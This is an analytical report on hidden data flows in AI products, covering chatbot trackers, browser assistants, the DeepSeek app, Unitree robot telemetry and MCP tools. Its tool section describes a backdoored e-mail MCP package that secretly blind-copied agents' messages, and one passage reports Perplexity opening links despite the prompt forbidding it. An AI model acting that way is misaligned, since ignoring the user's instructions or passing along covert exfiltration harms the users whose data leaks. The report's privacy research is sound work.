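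In November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity over what appears to be the same behaviour. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that the case depends on whether Comet's browsing-history setting works. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Comet sends the full address of each page, including any search terms in it, together with identifiers for the device and visitor. They say this happens when the setting is off and the assistant has not been opened, and that it stops in a tab once the user starts a conversation with the assistant there.

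The complaint names the same endpoint as the blog post but includes no test results, so it may not be independent confirmation. Perplexity had not yet answered the complaint. According to the complaint, Perplexity promises on its settings page that "Comet sends data to Perplexity only when necessary to complete your request". A user who types an address and never opens the assistant has made no request of Perplexity in the ordinary sense. The plaintiffs themselves suggest an innocent reason for sending addresses, to prepare prompts such as "Summarize this article" for the assistant's side panel, but they argue that this can't justify sending them while the panel is closed.

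Perplexity may also have a commercial motive. *Perplexity's Comet browser raises privacy questions over data collection* (2025) reports that chief executive Aravind Srinivas said one reason to build a browser was to learn about people's purchases, travel and browsing so the company could show them "hyper-personalized" adverts. Neither the blog post nor the lawsuit shows that Perplexity uses the addresses for this. The timing of a transfer also matters. Perplexity's extension did well in the audit because it sent only an address when someone asked for a summary, whereas Comet allegedly sends one for every page.

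Perplexity added a panel of privacy controls to Comet's home page in November 2025. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025) describes the browser as sending only "minimal context" to the company when needed. The blog author ran the June test seven months later.

Atlas could remember web content for users who turned on browser memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* explains that the company summarised this content on its own servers and used filters to keep out sensitive data such as government identity numbers. The filters were also supposed to exclude medical records, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of problems with AI systems. But Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that Atlas had kept a memory about registering for reproductive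 health services and another with a real doctor's name. OpenAI might not class either as a medical record, but a user who relied on the filters would probably have expected them to catch both. Her test does not show that OpenAI shared the information.

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would close its Atlas browser on 9 August (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). It planned to move some features to the ChatGPT desktop app and, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), to a Chrome extension. Auditors could examine the features in that extension the same way as Merlin or Sider.

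## Trackers on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots

Like shops and newspapers, chatbot companies often put trackers on their websites. A tracker is code from an advertising or analytics company that reports what visitors do. On a news site, it typically reports the address and title of the article someone is reading. Chatbot sites usually give each conversation its own address and a title that summarises what the user asked, so the same tracker can report, for example, that someone wants a pregnancy test.

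Two research teams measured this in the spring of 2026. A team at the University of California, Davis, which included Vekaria from the study of browser assistants, gave 20 chatbots the same simple test. A team at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, tested four chatbots under many different conditions.

### How the two teams tested

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 chatbots. They opened a new account on each site under an invented identity and typed "pregnancy test near me", which they chose because it combines a health question with an implied request for the user's location. They used Chrome, which did not block trackers, and recorded all traffic from opening the site until the chatbot finished its answer. Since each account had only one conversation, any mention of pregnancy in the traffic had to come from that prompt.

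Trackers often compress or encode the data they send, so a simple text search would miss much of it. The team first unpacked the data, then searched for the prompt, its keywords, the chat's title and URL, and the user's name and email address. They also searched for hashes of these. A hash function turns an email address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. An advertising company that already knows someone's email address can therefore compute the hash and recognise the person. SeaArt, one of the 20 services, sent TikTok a hashed email address.

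The Madrid team's preliminary report LeakyLM, summarised in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), covers ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The researchers ran differential tests, using each service as a guest, with a free account and with a paid one, where the service allowed it, and comparing sessions in which they accepted or refused non-essential cookies. On Grok, for example, Google Analytics received the address and title of the chat whether or not the user accepted cookies, but the trackers from Meta and TikTok started only after the user accepted them. On ChatGPT, Google Analytics received the same information only from people logged in to free accounts, even if they refused cookies.

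The team later extended the work to nine chatbot services and eight Android apps. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) report that all nine used at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites also sent trackers details of the conversation, such as its address or title. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8% of the third-party services remained active after the researchers refused cookies. Many of those services, however, may never have received anything from a chat.

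Rijo also reports that the team analysed each combination of settings only once, because pilot runs had given consistent results. This is a weakness, since providers often test changes on some of their users. If OpenAI included one of the test accounts in such a trial, the researchers could mistake the trial's effect for the effect of a cookie choice.

### One prompt on Genspark

Genspark, a general-purpose chatbot, sent information about the prompt to other companies in four ways. Jazlan and colleagues found that it put words from the prompt in the page's title, where trackers on the page could read them. It also sent the address of the chat to seven destinations, including Facebook, Google, Bing and TikTok. Many trackers report the current page's address by default, so sending it required no special code.

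The third way was session replay. A replay script copies the text on the page, which on a chatbot's site includes the conversation, and reports what the user clicks and types. Genspark used Clarity, Microsoft's session-replay service. Clarity received the exact prompt and part of the answer, "Here are a few pregnancy test options near you". It also received the user's name and email address, because Genspark displayed them on the page.

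Finally, Genspark showed a Google map of nearby places and put the user's whole prompt in the web address that the browser used to load the map. If the user had logged in to Google, the browser could send Google cookies with this request that linked the prompt to their account. Google does not need the user's exact words to draw a map. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark could look up the places on its own servers and send Google only the coordinates.

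A few weeks later, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Penny for Your Prompts*. When they tested Genspark between 6 and 20 May, trackers from Google, Meta, Microsoft, X and the Korean company Naver received the chat's title, but none received the full prompt or the user's email address. Genspark may have changed its site in the meantime. The search methods also differed. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching for the prompt as typed and in the encoding used for web addresses, which would miss a prompt inside a compressed replay.

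### How common the transfers are

Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. They counted 47 such companies, including those that received only technical data. More seriously, 15 chatbots shared the chat's address or identifier, and Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable conversation text to Clarity.

In the paper's detailed results, only ten of the 15 chatbots sent the full address, while the others sent an identifier for the chat. The 15 also include Gemini, whose recipient was Google, which is not a third party in that case by the paper's own definition.

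Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn are the clearest cases of undisclosed data flows in the study. Their privacy policies name some of the companies that receive data, but not Microsoft or Clarity. By contrast, Claude and OpenRouter list many of the third parties on their sites and describe what data they share.

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots, including 17 for education, health or legal questions. They found that 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. One health chatbot sent a prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same request, so both companies received them already linked. The researchers accepted all cookies, so their figures don't show what happens to people who refuse them.

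Their study also explains why a test with a single prompt can miss transfers. The researchers used a modified browser that logged which script read which part of the page, and they repeated the test with one user action at a time. Six of the nine chatbots they examined this way sent the prompt or the chat's title to a tracker when the user submitted a prompt. All nine did so when the user went back to an earlier chat. A new chat often has no title until the chatbot has answered, and by then the tracker has already sent its report. When the user returns to the chat, the tracker reports a new page view, this time with the title.

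Bekos and colleagues conclude that the trackers capture conversations inadvertently, because they use the same functions to read page titles and addresses on every site. The code supports this explanation, but it can't show whether a chatbot company knew about the transfers and left the trackers in place.

### When an address gives access to the chat

Whether a company can read a chat once it has the address depends on how the chatbot protects the page. The IMDEA team found these default settings in the spring of 2026:

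| Service | Who could open a chat with its address |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Only the owner, unless the owner shared it |
| Claude | Only the owner, unless the owner shared it |
| Perplexity, with an account | Only the owner, unless the owner shared it |
| Perplexity, as a guest | Anyone |
| Grok | Anyone, unless a user with an account restricted access |

When Grok sent Meta the address of an ordinary chat, it let Meta open the chat. The address of a private ChatGPT conversation only lets the recipient recognise the same chat again. An address can still reveal something about a chat if it contains the user's words. Perplexity, for example, put roughly the first 30 characters of the user's first question in the address.

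Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that on all nine services in the later IMDEA study, anyone could open a deliberately shared chat without logging in, and that nine third parties had code on the pages displaying these chats. Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, reports that Grok's shared-chat pages sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok.

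The IMDEA team's preliminary report acknowledges that the team has no evidence that any tracker company read the chats. According to Cornelißen, the researchers placed test links in Grok conversations to see whether anyone would open them, and the links received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. The visits show that some person or program had obtained the links, but not that it was an advertising company. A chatbot may open links itself, as Perplexity repeatedly did in the same study, even when the prompt told it not to.

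In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argues that the preliminary report is more dramatic than its evidence justifies. ndurner points out that only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have given trackers access to conversations, while ChatGPT and Claude sent addresses, titles and information about the user. This is a fair criticism of the claim that all four chatbots expose conversations, but a title can still reveal the sensitive part of a chat, especially if it arrives with an identifier for the user. The criticism doesn't apply to the Clarity findings of Jazlan and colleagues, because Clarity received the text directly.

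### Forwarding that the browser cannot show

A chatbot company can also share data from its own server, without another company's tracker in the user's browser. In this method, called server-side forwarding, the page first reports an event to the chatbot company's server, such as a certain user opening a certain chat. The server then sends the report to an advertising company. Meta, TikTok and others offer interfaces for receiving such reports. An ad blocker can't stop the server from sending the report, because that transfer doesn't pass through the browser.

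The IMDEA team inferred from a configuration file that Anthropic forwards data about Claude users. Claude's website uses Segment, a service that distributes analytics data, and the browser downloads Segment's configuration file from a domain that belongs to Anthropic. The file listed eleven destinations, which according to Cornelißen included Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok, Reddit and Google. According to the researchers, the forwarded data includes the user's email address and the chat's URL. However, the settings for Facebook explicitly blocked the conversation's title.

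Like an internet address found in a device's firmware, this evidence shows what Anthropic had set up, but not that any of the eleven companies received a particular record. The researchers found no sign of the forwarding when they refused non-essential cookies, so refusing them seems to protect Claude's users better than an ad blocker would.

The evidence on Grok comes from the first transfer. After a user who had accepted all cookies sent three messages, the page sent the chat's address and title to a server running Google Tag Manager, another tool for distributing such data. The data also included the identifiers that Meta and TikTok store in cookies to recognise people. xAI has no obvious reason to collect TikTok's identifier this way unless it planned to send it to TikTok. But confirming the second transfer would require access to the provider's servers or the recipient's records.

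### What a count of third parties leaves out

Researchers usually identify third parties by the domains that a browser contacts. This misses analytics that a provider routes through its own domain. Jazlan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Copilot sends Clarity data to a Copilot address. They saw message identifiers and the order of the messages in this data, but no readable conversation text. ChatGPT sent requests to its own domain with fields that belong to Datadog and Statsig, two companies that provide monitoring and analytics. The researchers counted these requests as first-party traffic, but noted that they might carry analytics data.

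Counts of third parties also depend on how researchers treat companies that run both a chatbot and an advertising business. Gemini sends page titles to Google Analytics, but Jazlan and colleagues don't count this as sharing with a third party because Google owns both. They also found no third parties on Meta AI or Duck.ai, though Duck.ai doesn't track its users and removes their IP addresses before forwarding requests to model providers. Oliveira and colleagues count the advertising and analytics services of Google, Microsoft and Meta as third parties even on those companies' own chatbots. This is partly why they found third parties on every service and Jazlan and colleagues found none on three.

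The stricter rule covers Google's use of Gemini but not a chatbot company that builds its own advertising system, as OpenAI has done to support the adverts in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026), a post by a security blogger, describes a cookie that OpenAI links to a person's ChatGPT account. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put OpenAI's code on their websites, and this code sends OpenAI the cookie and information about the page the person is visiting. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and saw the code from 936 advertisers in several months of recorded traffic.

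Here the data flows towards the chatbot company, so OpenAI is the third party on a shop's website. A researcher who records only what leaves ChatGPT's website would miss this flow. ChatGPT users might still reasonably want to know about it, because OpenAI can connect their shopping with the account that holds their conversations.

### Private modes

Some chatbots offer a private or temporary mode, usually with a promise not to save the conversation. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in this mode on seven services and found no conversation data or user identity going to third parties. Five of the seven still contacted third parties, but only Datadog, Google and the map company Mapbox received anything.

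The IMDEA team seems to disagree. It warned users of Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and, until April, Perplexity that the transfers occurred whether or not they used private mode. But its preliminary report doesn't give separate traffic results for private chats, so it is less convincing on this point than the direct test by Jazlan and colleagues.

The two teams may also have tested different versions of the sites. Perplexity removed Meta's tracker on 3 April, so anyone who tested it later would have found less. The length of the recording also matters, because Jazlan and colleagues started recording a private session only when the private mode began and stopped after one answer. They would have missed anything a tracker collected when the ordinary page first loaded, or when a user later shared the chat. Neither team could observe server-side forwarding in private mode.

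The reduction in tracking is also smaller than it looks. The study's companion website reports a fall from 178 pairs of chatbots and third-party domains to 13. But the 178 pairs come from all 20 chatbots, including heavily tracked ones like SeaArt that had no private mode, while the 13 come only from chatbots that had one. The website also counts ten services with a private mode, while the paper lists seven. None of this affects the more important finding that no conversation data reached third parties in the recorded private sessions.

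### Company responses and fixes

ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had seen collecting conversation data, which the researchers confirmed before submitting their paper. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the problem. Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged the report, and four other companies said they had forwarded it to the right teams.

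These fixes are encouraging, but an outsider can confirm only that the browser no longer sends the data. A company could remove a tracker from its page and start forwarding the same data from its servers, and the browser's traffic might not show it. There is no evidence that OpenAI or xAI did this after removing those trackers.

The IMDEA team told xAI about its findings on 17 April. According to Cornelißen, xAI never replied, and on 10 September anyone with the address of a Grok chat could still open it by default. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it. The team also reported its findings to data protection authorities. Spain's authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, to discuss them in June.

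### Doe v. Perplexity

Perplexity removed Meta's tracker three days after a user sued Perplexity, Meta and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiff in *Doe v. Perplexity* alleged that trackers had sent complete and partial transcripts of his conversations to Meta and Google, and that Perplexity received advertising and analytics benefits in exchange. *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026) reports that the complaint called Perplexity's incognito mode a "sham" because the transfers allegedly continued while it was on. Perplexity's spokesman told RWC Pulse that nobody had served the company with a lawsuit matching that description, so it could not verify the claims.

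The IMDEA team's findings support part of the complaint. Before the removal, Meta's tracker received the conversation's address and a cookie that identified the browser. The address contained the beginning of the user's question, and for guests it also gave access to the whole chat. But the researchers did not report seeing Perplexity's website send complete transcripts to Meta or Google, which is a much stronger allegation.

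The court never decided whether the allegations were true. After the judge refused to let the plaintiff remain anonymous, the case became *Noel v. Perplexity*. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports that Noel withdrew it on 1 May, before any defendant had answered the complaint. Because he withdrew it without prejudice, he can file the claims again.

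Less than two weeks later, a ChatGPT user in California filed a similar suit, *Couture v. OpenAI*, alleging that trackers on ChatGPT's website sent conversation topics and email addresses to Meta and Google (PPC Land, *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*, 2026). Batt's analysis of the Perplexity case suggests that suits like this will depend heavily on whether users consented. Agreeing to a general privacy policy might not count as consent, and California's privacy law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A company could avoid the problem by clearly asking users before it shares their chats, although many would probably refuse.

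## Taking software apart: the DeepSeek app and a Unitree robot

A traffic recording shows only what a program did during the test. Analysts who take the program apart can also find functions that the test never triggered, the settings that control when and where it sends data, and sometimes the text of a message before encryption. Programs often contain code that never runs, such as unused parts of a ready-made component, so analysts who read the code without running it (static analysis) try to confirm what they find by watching the program run.

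Two investigations in 2025 combined these methods. One examined the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become the most popular iPhone app. The other examined a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. In both cases, some people publicly described what the software could do as something it had done.

### What NowSecure found in the DeepSeek app

NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security tests of mobile apps, read the code of DeepSeek's iPhone app and ran it on real devices. In the code, the analysts found a function that encrypted data with an outdated cipher and a key stored in the app. They had to run the app to learn what the function was protecting. It was a user ID the app had generated, which matters less than a password or a conversation.

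iPhones normally block apps from sending unencrypted data. DeepSeek's developers had switched this protection off for the whole app, so it could have sent any data unencrypted, but the recordings show it sending a more limited set of data this way. On first launch, the app sent unencrypted requests containing the phone's language, its operating system and an organisation identifier, followed by a larger device profile that was partly encrypted. NowSecure lists prompts among the data at risk, but the addresses that handled chats used encryption.

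These are security flaws that let a stranger on the network read or alter data, which has no obvious benefit for DeepSeek. AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers* quotes NowSecure's co-founder Andrew Hoog as saying that DeepSeek was neglecting fundamental security practices "either intentionally or unintentionally", but the app's code couldn't show which.

The app also sent data about the device and the app's performance to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Developers set up such connections deliberately, though they may only want to learn about crashes and slow screens. NowSecure found that the Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States, on an American telecommunications company's network. An auditor who checked only the machine's location or the network's owner would have missed the connection to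 ByteDance.

Hoog told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that some of the app's data collection was close to advanced fingerprinting, which means recognising a device from its combination of characteristics. For example, the app collected the phone's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name. The code is weaker evidence for this concern. NowSecure lists functions that could help with fingerprinting, such as reading free disk space, but many apps use them for ordinary purposes. DeepSeek had also declared to Apple a reason for using each category of these functions that the analysts found.

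None of this shows that ByteDance received anyone's conversations. In NowSecure's list, the addresses that handled chats belonged to DeepSeek. The Volcengine addresses had names that suggest they were used for performance monitoring, settings and logs.

### What DeepSeek told the Korean regulator

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent a formal inquiry to DeepSeek's headquarters and, with specialist institutions, began analysing the service's traffic during use, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. By mid-February 2025, the commission had seen user information going to ByteDance, but The Korea Times (2025) reported that the commission still needed to find out why.

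On 15 February, DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores on the commission's recommendation, though existing users could keep using it. The commission announced its findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had transferred user data to three companies in China and one in the United States during the app's month in the stores. DeepSeek did not ask users for consent or mention the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate behind Volcengine, received what users typed into the chatbot as well as information about their devices, networks and apps.

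DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers to Volcano and said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience. According to the commission's statement, DeepSeek argued that Volcano "operates as a separate legal entity unrelated to ByteDance operations" and gave assurances that nobody would use the information for marketing. The commission replied that there was no need to send the contents of prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia and a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives the date as 10 March.

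These transfers fit the definition of an undisclosed data flow, and because DeepSeek admitted to them, they are better established than most flows that researchers have inferred from outside. The number of people affected is much less certain. The commission estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred information from 1.5 million users, which appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. If so, someone who used the app every day would be counted 30 times.

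The press accounts don't explain how the prompts reached Volcano. The app may have included them in data it sent to Volcano directly, or DeepSeek may have forwarded them from its own servers, which monitoring the user's phone would not reveal. The commission could ask about both routes and the purpose of the transfer.

The inquiry also cleared up a point that had counted against DeepSeek. Its privacy policy stated that it collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify the person typing. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how governments responded to the company, DeepSeek told the commission that it had written this passage before deciding what data to collect, and that it had never collected keystroke data. App analysts could partly check that answer by looking for code that records the timing of keystrokes. They could not check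 the assurance about marketing in a similar way, because any such use would happen on other companies' computers.

The commission recommended that DeepSeek destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for overseas transfers and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It classed these as corrections of clear violations. Other recommendations, such as appointing a representative in Korea, concerned improvements where the law was less clear. According to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025), DeepSeek had already added, on 17 March, an option for users to keep their prompts out of AI training.

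Downloads resumed on 28 April. Lee (2025) reports in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* that the company had formally accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Acceptance gave the corrections the force of an order, and DeepSeek had 60 days to report what it had done. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. Users had no way to confirm that Volcano had deleted their prompts.

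### When a regulator gets no answer

A regulator's questions are useful only if the company answers them. When Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek similar questions in January 2025, the company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The next day, the authority banned it from processing Italians' data, and Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek cooperated more in Korea, which they attribute partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement.

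Germany had even less success. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transfers data to China. The companies did not have to act on the notice, and they left the app in their German stores. Christakis and Raj also doubt part of the legal argument. They point out that, under European guidelines, the special rules on international transfers don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users, although the company still has other duties.

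A committee of the US House of Representatives went much further, according to Radio Free Asia. It accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to the telecommunications company China Mobile. Such a connection would give the state a way to obtain the data, but it wouldn't show that the state had done so. The Korean findings don't show this either, because the recipients they identify are companies.

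### What the Unitree robot sent

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot with microphones, cameras and a voice assistant, so a buyer could reasonably ask the same questions about it as about a smart speaker. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart at Alias Robotics, the robot-security company he founded, studied its software and recorded what it sent over the network. Because he had access to the software on his own robot, he could read messages that an ordinary traffic recording would have shown only in encrypted form.

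The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up. It was set to send a status report every 300 seconds. Mayoral-Vilches captured several of these reports, each about 4.5 kilobytes, in a ten-minute session on 9 September 2025. The table separates what he read in these messages from what he found only in the software.

| Data | What the software contained | In the captured reports |
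|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints and orientation | A service that reports the robot's state | Yes |
| Running programs, processor and memory use | The same service | Yes |
| Sound | A voice service that reads the microphones continuously | No |
| Video | A camera feed and a component for streaming to Amazon's cloud | No |
| Maps and location | Laser scans and satellite positioning | No |

The full report nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted. In the shorter companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) are more careful in one passage, acknowledging that their limited inspection of the telemetry could not confirm surveillance through these sensors. Some news reports omitted this uncertainty. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, for example, states that captured samples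 show the robot sending sound from its microphones and video from its cameras.

The small amount of data is also evidence against continuous video, at least to these two servers. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one and 27,301 bytes to the other. The first figure averages about 2.5 kilobits per second, which is less than an ordinary phone call needs and far too little for video. Both papers give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same server, but that is about 400 times higher and can't be the session average. A reader who relied on it could easily conclude that the robot was streaming video.

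The periodic reports alone don't explain the smaller figure. At one report every 300 seconds, the robot would send two or three reports in ten minutes, which would account for less than a tenth of the data sent to the first server. Mayoral-Vilches interprets the total as a sustained flow instead of periodic updates, but he doesn't identify the rest of the data. The robot also connected to a third server for its chat function, and the captured reports don't show what it sent there. Speech could therefore have left the robot by that route, as it would with most voice assistants.

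### What owners knew, and Unitree's reply

Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, request for consent or option to turn the reporting off. The robot gave no visible or audible sign that it was sending data. On this evidence, even the battery and joint readings were an undisclosed data flow. The data apparently went to the manufacturer, because the server addresses in the robot's settings belong to Unitree's domain.

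Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. According to Tiger Brokers' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, the company said that once a user authorises a robot to join a network, the robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own country. Unitree said it would not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation.

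Much of what Mayoral-Vilches captured could count as health status, but most owners probably wouldn't expect that phrase to cover joint positions and a list of running programs. Connecting a robot to Wi-Fi is also poor evidence that its owner has agreed to the reports. Mayoral-Vilches and Unitree also disagree about where the servers are. Mayoral-Vilches places them in China. The robot's settings list one server for China and a default "global" one for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account a little better. But these names don't establish where the servers are, and even knowing that wouldn't tell us who can read the data.

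A year later, when the robot appeared at a Berlin trade fair in September 2026, the dispute was still open. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reports that no independent audit of the whole platform had resolved it. A longer recording of every connection, including the one for chat, would answer much of the question about sound and video. To learn what Unitree does with the data, somebody would need to question the company, as the Korean commission questioned DeepSeek.

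### A flaw or a design

Makris and Finisterre had independently found a serious flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots. It could let an attacker within range take control, whether or not anyone at Unitree intended that. The telemetry is a separate problem, though news reports often conflated the two. It worked as its designers had configured it and required no break-in, so Unitree could fix the Bluetooth flaw completely and still receive the telemetry data. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes for the security problems and would release them soon.

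Intent is hard to establish for either problem. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* quotes Makris asking whether Unitree creates such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and adding that "both answers are equally bad". That may be true for a buyer who wants a safe robot, but the difference matters to someone investigating whether the robot serves a hidden principal, because a vulnerability created through carelessness wasn't meant to benefit anyone.

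An earlier Unitree robot, the Go1, led to the same argument. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, calling the robot's vulnerability intentional. According to the summary in Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw, update imminent*, Unitree later said that hackers had illegally obtained the management keys for another company's remote-access service, which newer models do not use.

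Mayoral-Vilches argues that the G1's telemetry was built for covert collection, partly because the robot encrypts its settings and restarts the reporting service if someone stops it, which makes the reports hard to turn off. These features are weak evidence of intent, because one would expect them from a company worried about hackers and competitors as well as from one hiding surveillance. Elsewhere in the report, he himself praises the encryption as exceptional security engineering that protects Unitree's intellectual property and its users' data. Manufacturers also have good reasons to restart a robot's services automatically when they fail.

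### What the app leaves on the server

Taking software apart works best when most of the processing happens on the device. An AI assistant's app is usually a thin client, a program that leaves most processing to a server. Even a complete analysis of DeepSeek's app would not reveal, for example, which filters the company applies to answers or how long it keeps conversations.

DeepSeek, for example, added a training opt-out in Korea. An analyst could confirm that the app has the switch and sends the user's choice to the server. But nobody outside the company can inspect the software that determines whether DeepSeek then leaves that person's prompts out of its training data.

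The server can also change what the app does. Some of the addresses in NowSecure's list have names that suggest the app downloads settings from them. If so, two people with the same version could have apps that behave differently, and an analysis might go out of date without an update to the app. NowSecure recommends testing every new version, but this wouldn't catch a change the company makes only on its servers.

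The robot carried much more software than a chatbot app, including the programs that control its movement, but its chat function also relied on a remote server. Mayoral-Vilches could take the whole machine apart, down to its circuit boards, without gaining access to the software on that server.

DeepSeek's open-weight models are a partial exception, because outsiders can test their own copies, for example with politically sensitive prompts. Running a model locally also avoids sending prompts to DeepSeek, although NowSecure warns that the model's built-in censorship remains. But a downloaded copy does not include the software that DeepSeek runs around the model, and outsiders can't confirm that DeepSeek's own service uses the same weights.

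## Tools that AI agents call: hidden copies and paid placements

AI agents use tools to search for hotels or send e-mail, and the people who write and run those tools often have no connection to the company behind the assistant. These developers and operators receive data from the conversation and supply text that the model uses in its answer. Many offer their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024.

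### What passes between an agent and a tool

Suppose someone recovering from surgery asks an agent to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The agent's software has already connected to a travel company's MCP server and received a list of its tools, which describes what each tool does and what information it needs. The model reads the descriptions, chooses the hotel search and fills in the fields from the conversation. As with any tool call, the software sends the request to the server and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from.

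When an assistant calls a travel company's search tool, the company may learn about the user's surgery if the model mentions it in a search field. The company can also put a hotel that pays it at the top of the results. The user sees neither unless the assistant displays the exchange. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users what a tool is about to receive, partly to prevent leaks, and let them refuse. But it doesn't require any particular design, and few people would want to approve every search.

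Tools can also leak data to the company that runs the model. Yan, Xu and colleagues (*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, 2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers. In 1,317 of them, or 12.4%, they found a path by which passwords, access keys or personal details could reach a log, an outgoing request or the tool's result. For example, if a tool fails and its error message contains a password, the agent's software passes the message to the model like any other result. The tool's code contains no command to send the password anywhere, so an analyst who looks only for outgoing connections would miss this leak. The 12.4% covers servers with possible leaks, including those that would only write a password to a log on the user's own computer.

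### The e-mail tool that sent blind copies

Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software. In September 2025, someone outside the company published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package let AI assistants send e-mail through a Postmark account. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the impostor used the first 15 versions to win users' trust. The next version, 1.0.16, added a backdoor that secretly copied e-mails to an outside server. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and that its own service was secure. It advised users to remove the package, check their e-mail logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by e-mail.

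The security company Koi noticed the backdoor when its software, which watches for changes in how packages behave, flagged version 1.0.16. Koi's researchers found one added line, which put a fixed address in the blind-copy (BCC) field. They asked the developer for an explanation and got no reply. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

Postmark and Koi both describe this as deliberate theft. A developer who copied test messages to himself and forgot to remove the line could have published the same code. But an honest developer would have had strong reason to warn users after Koi contacted him, so the silence and the deletion support the claim of theft.

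Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code of the last version, 1.0.18, which shows why users were unlikely to notice. The model supplied the recipient, subject and text, and the package added the hidden address afterwards. Someone who checked each tool call before it ran would not have seen the address, and the tool's reply to the model named only the intended recipient. A record of the endpoints the package contacted would also have looked normal, because Postmark itself delivered the copy. To find the address, an auditor had to read the code, decrypt the request to Postmark or check the e-mail logs.

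In the code of version 1.0.18, only one of the package's two tools for sending e-mail contained the added line. E-mails that users sent from a template went out without the hidden copy, so reports that the package copied every e-mail were slightly exaggerated.

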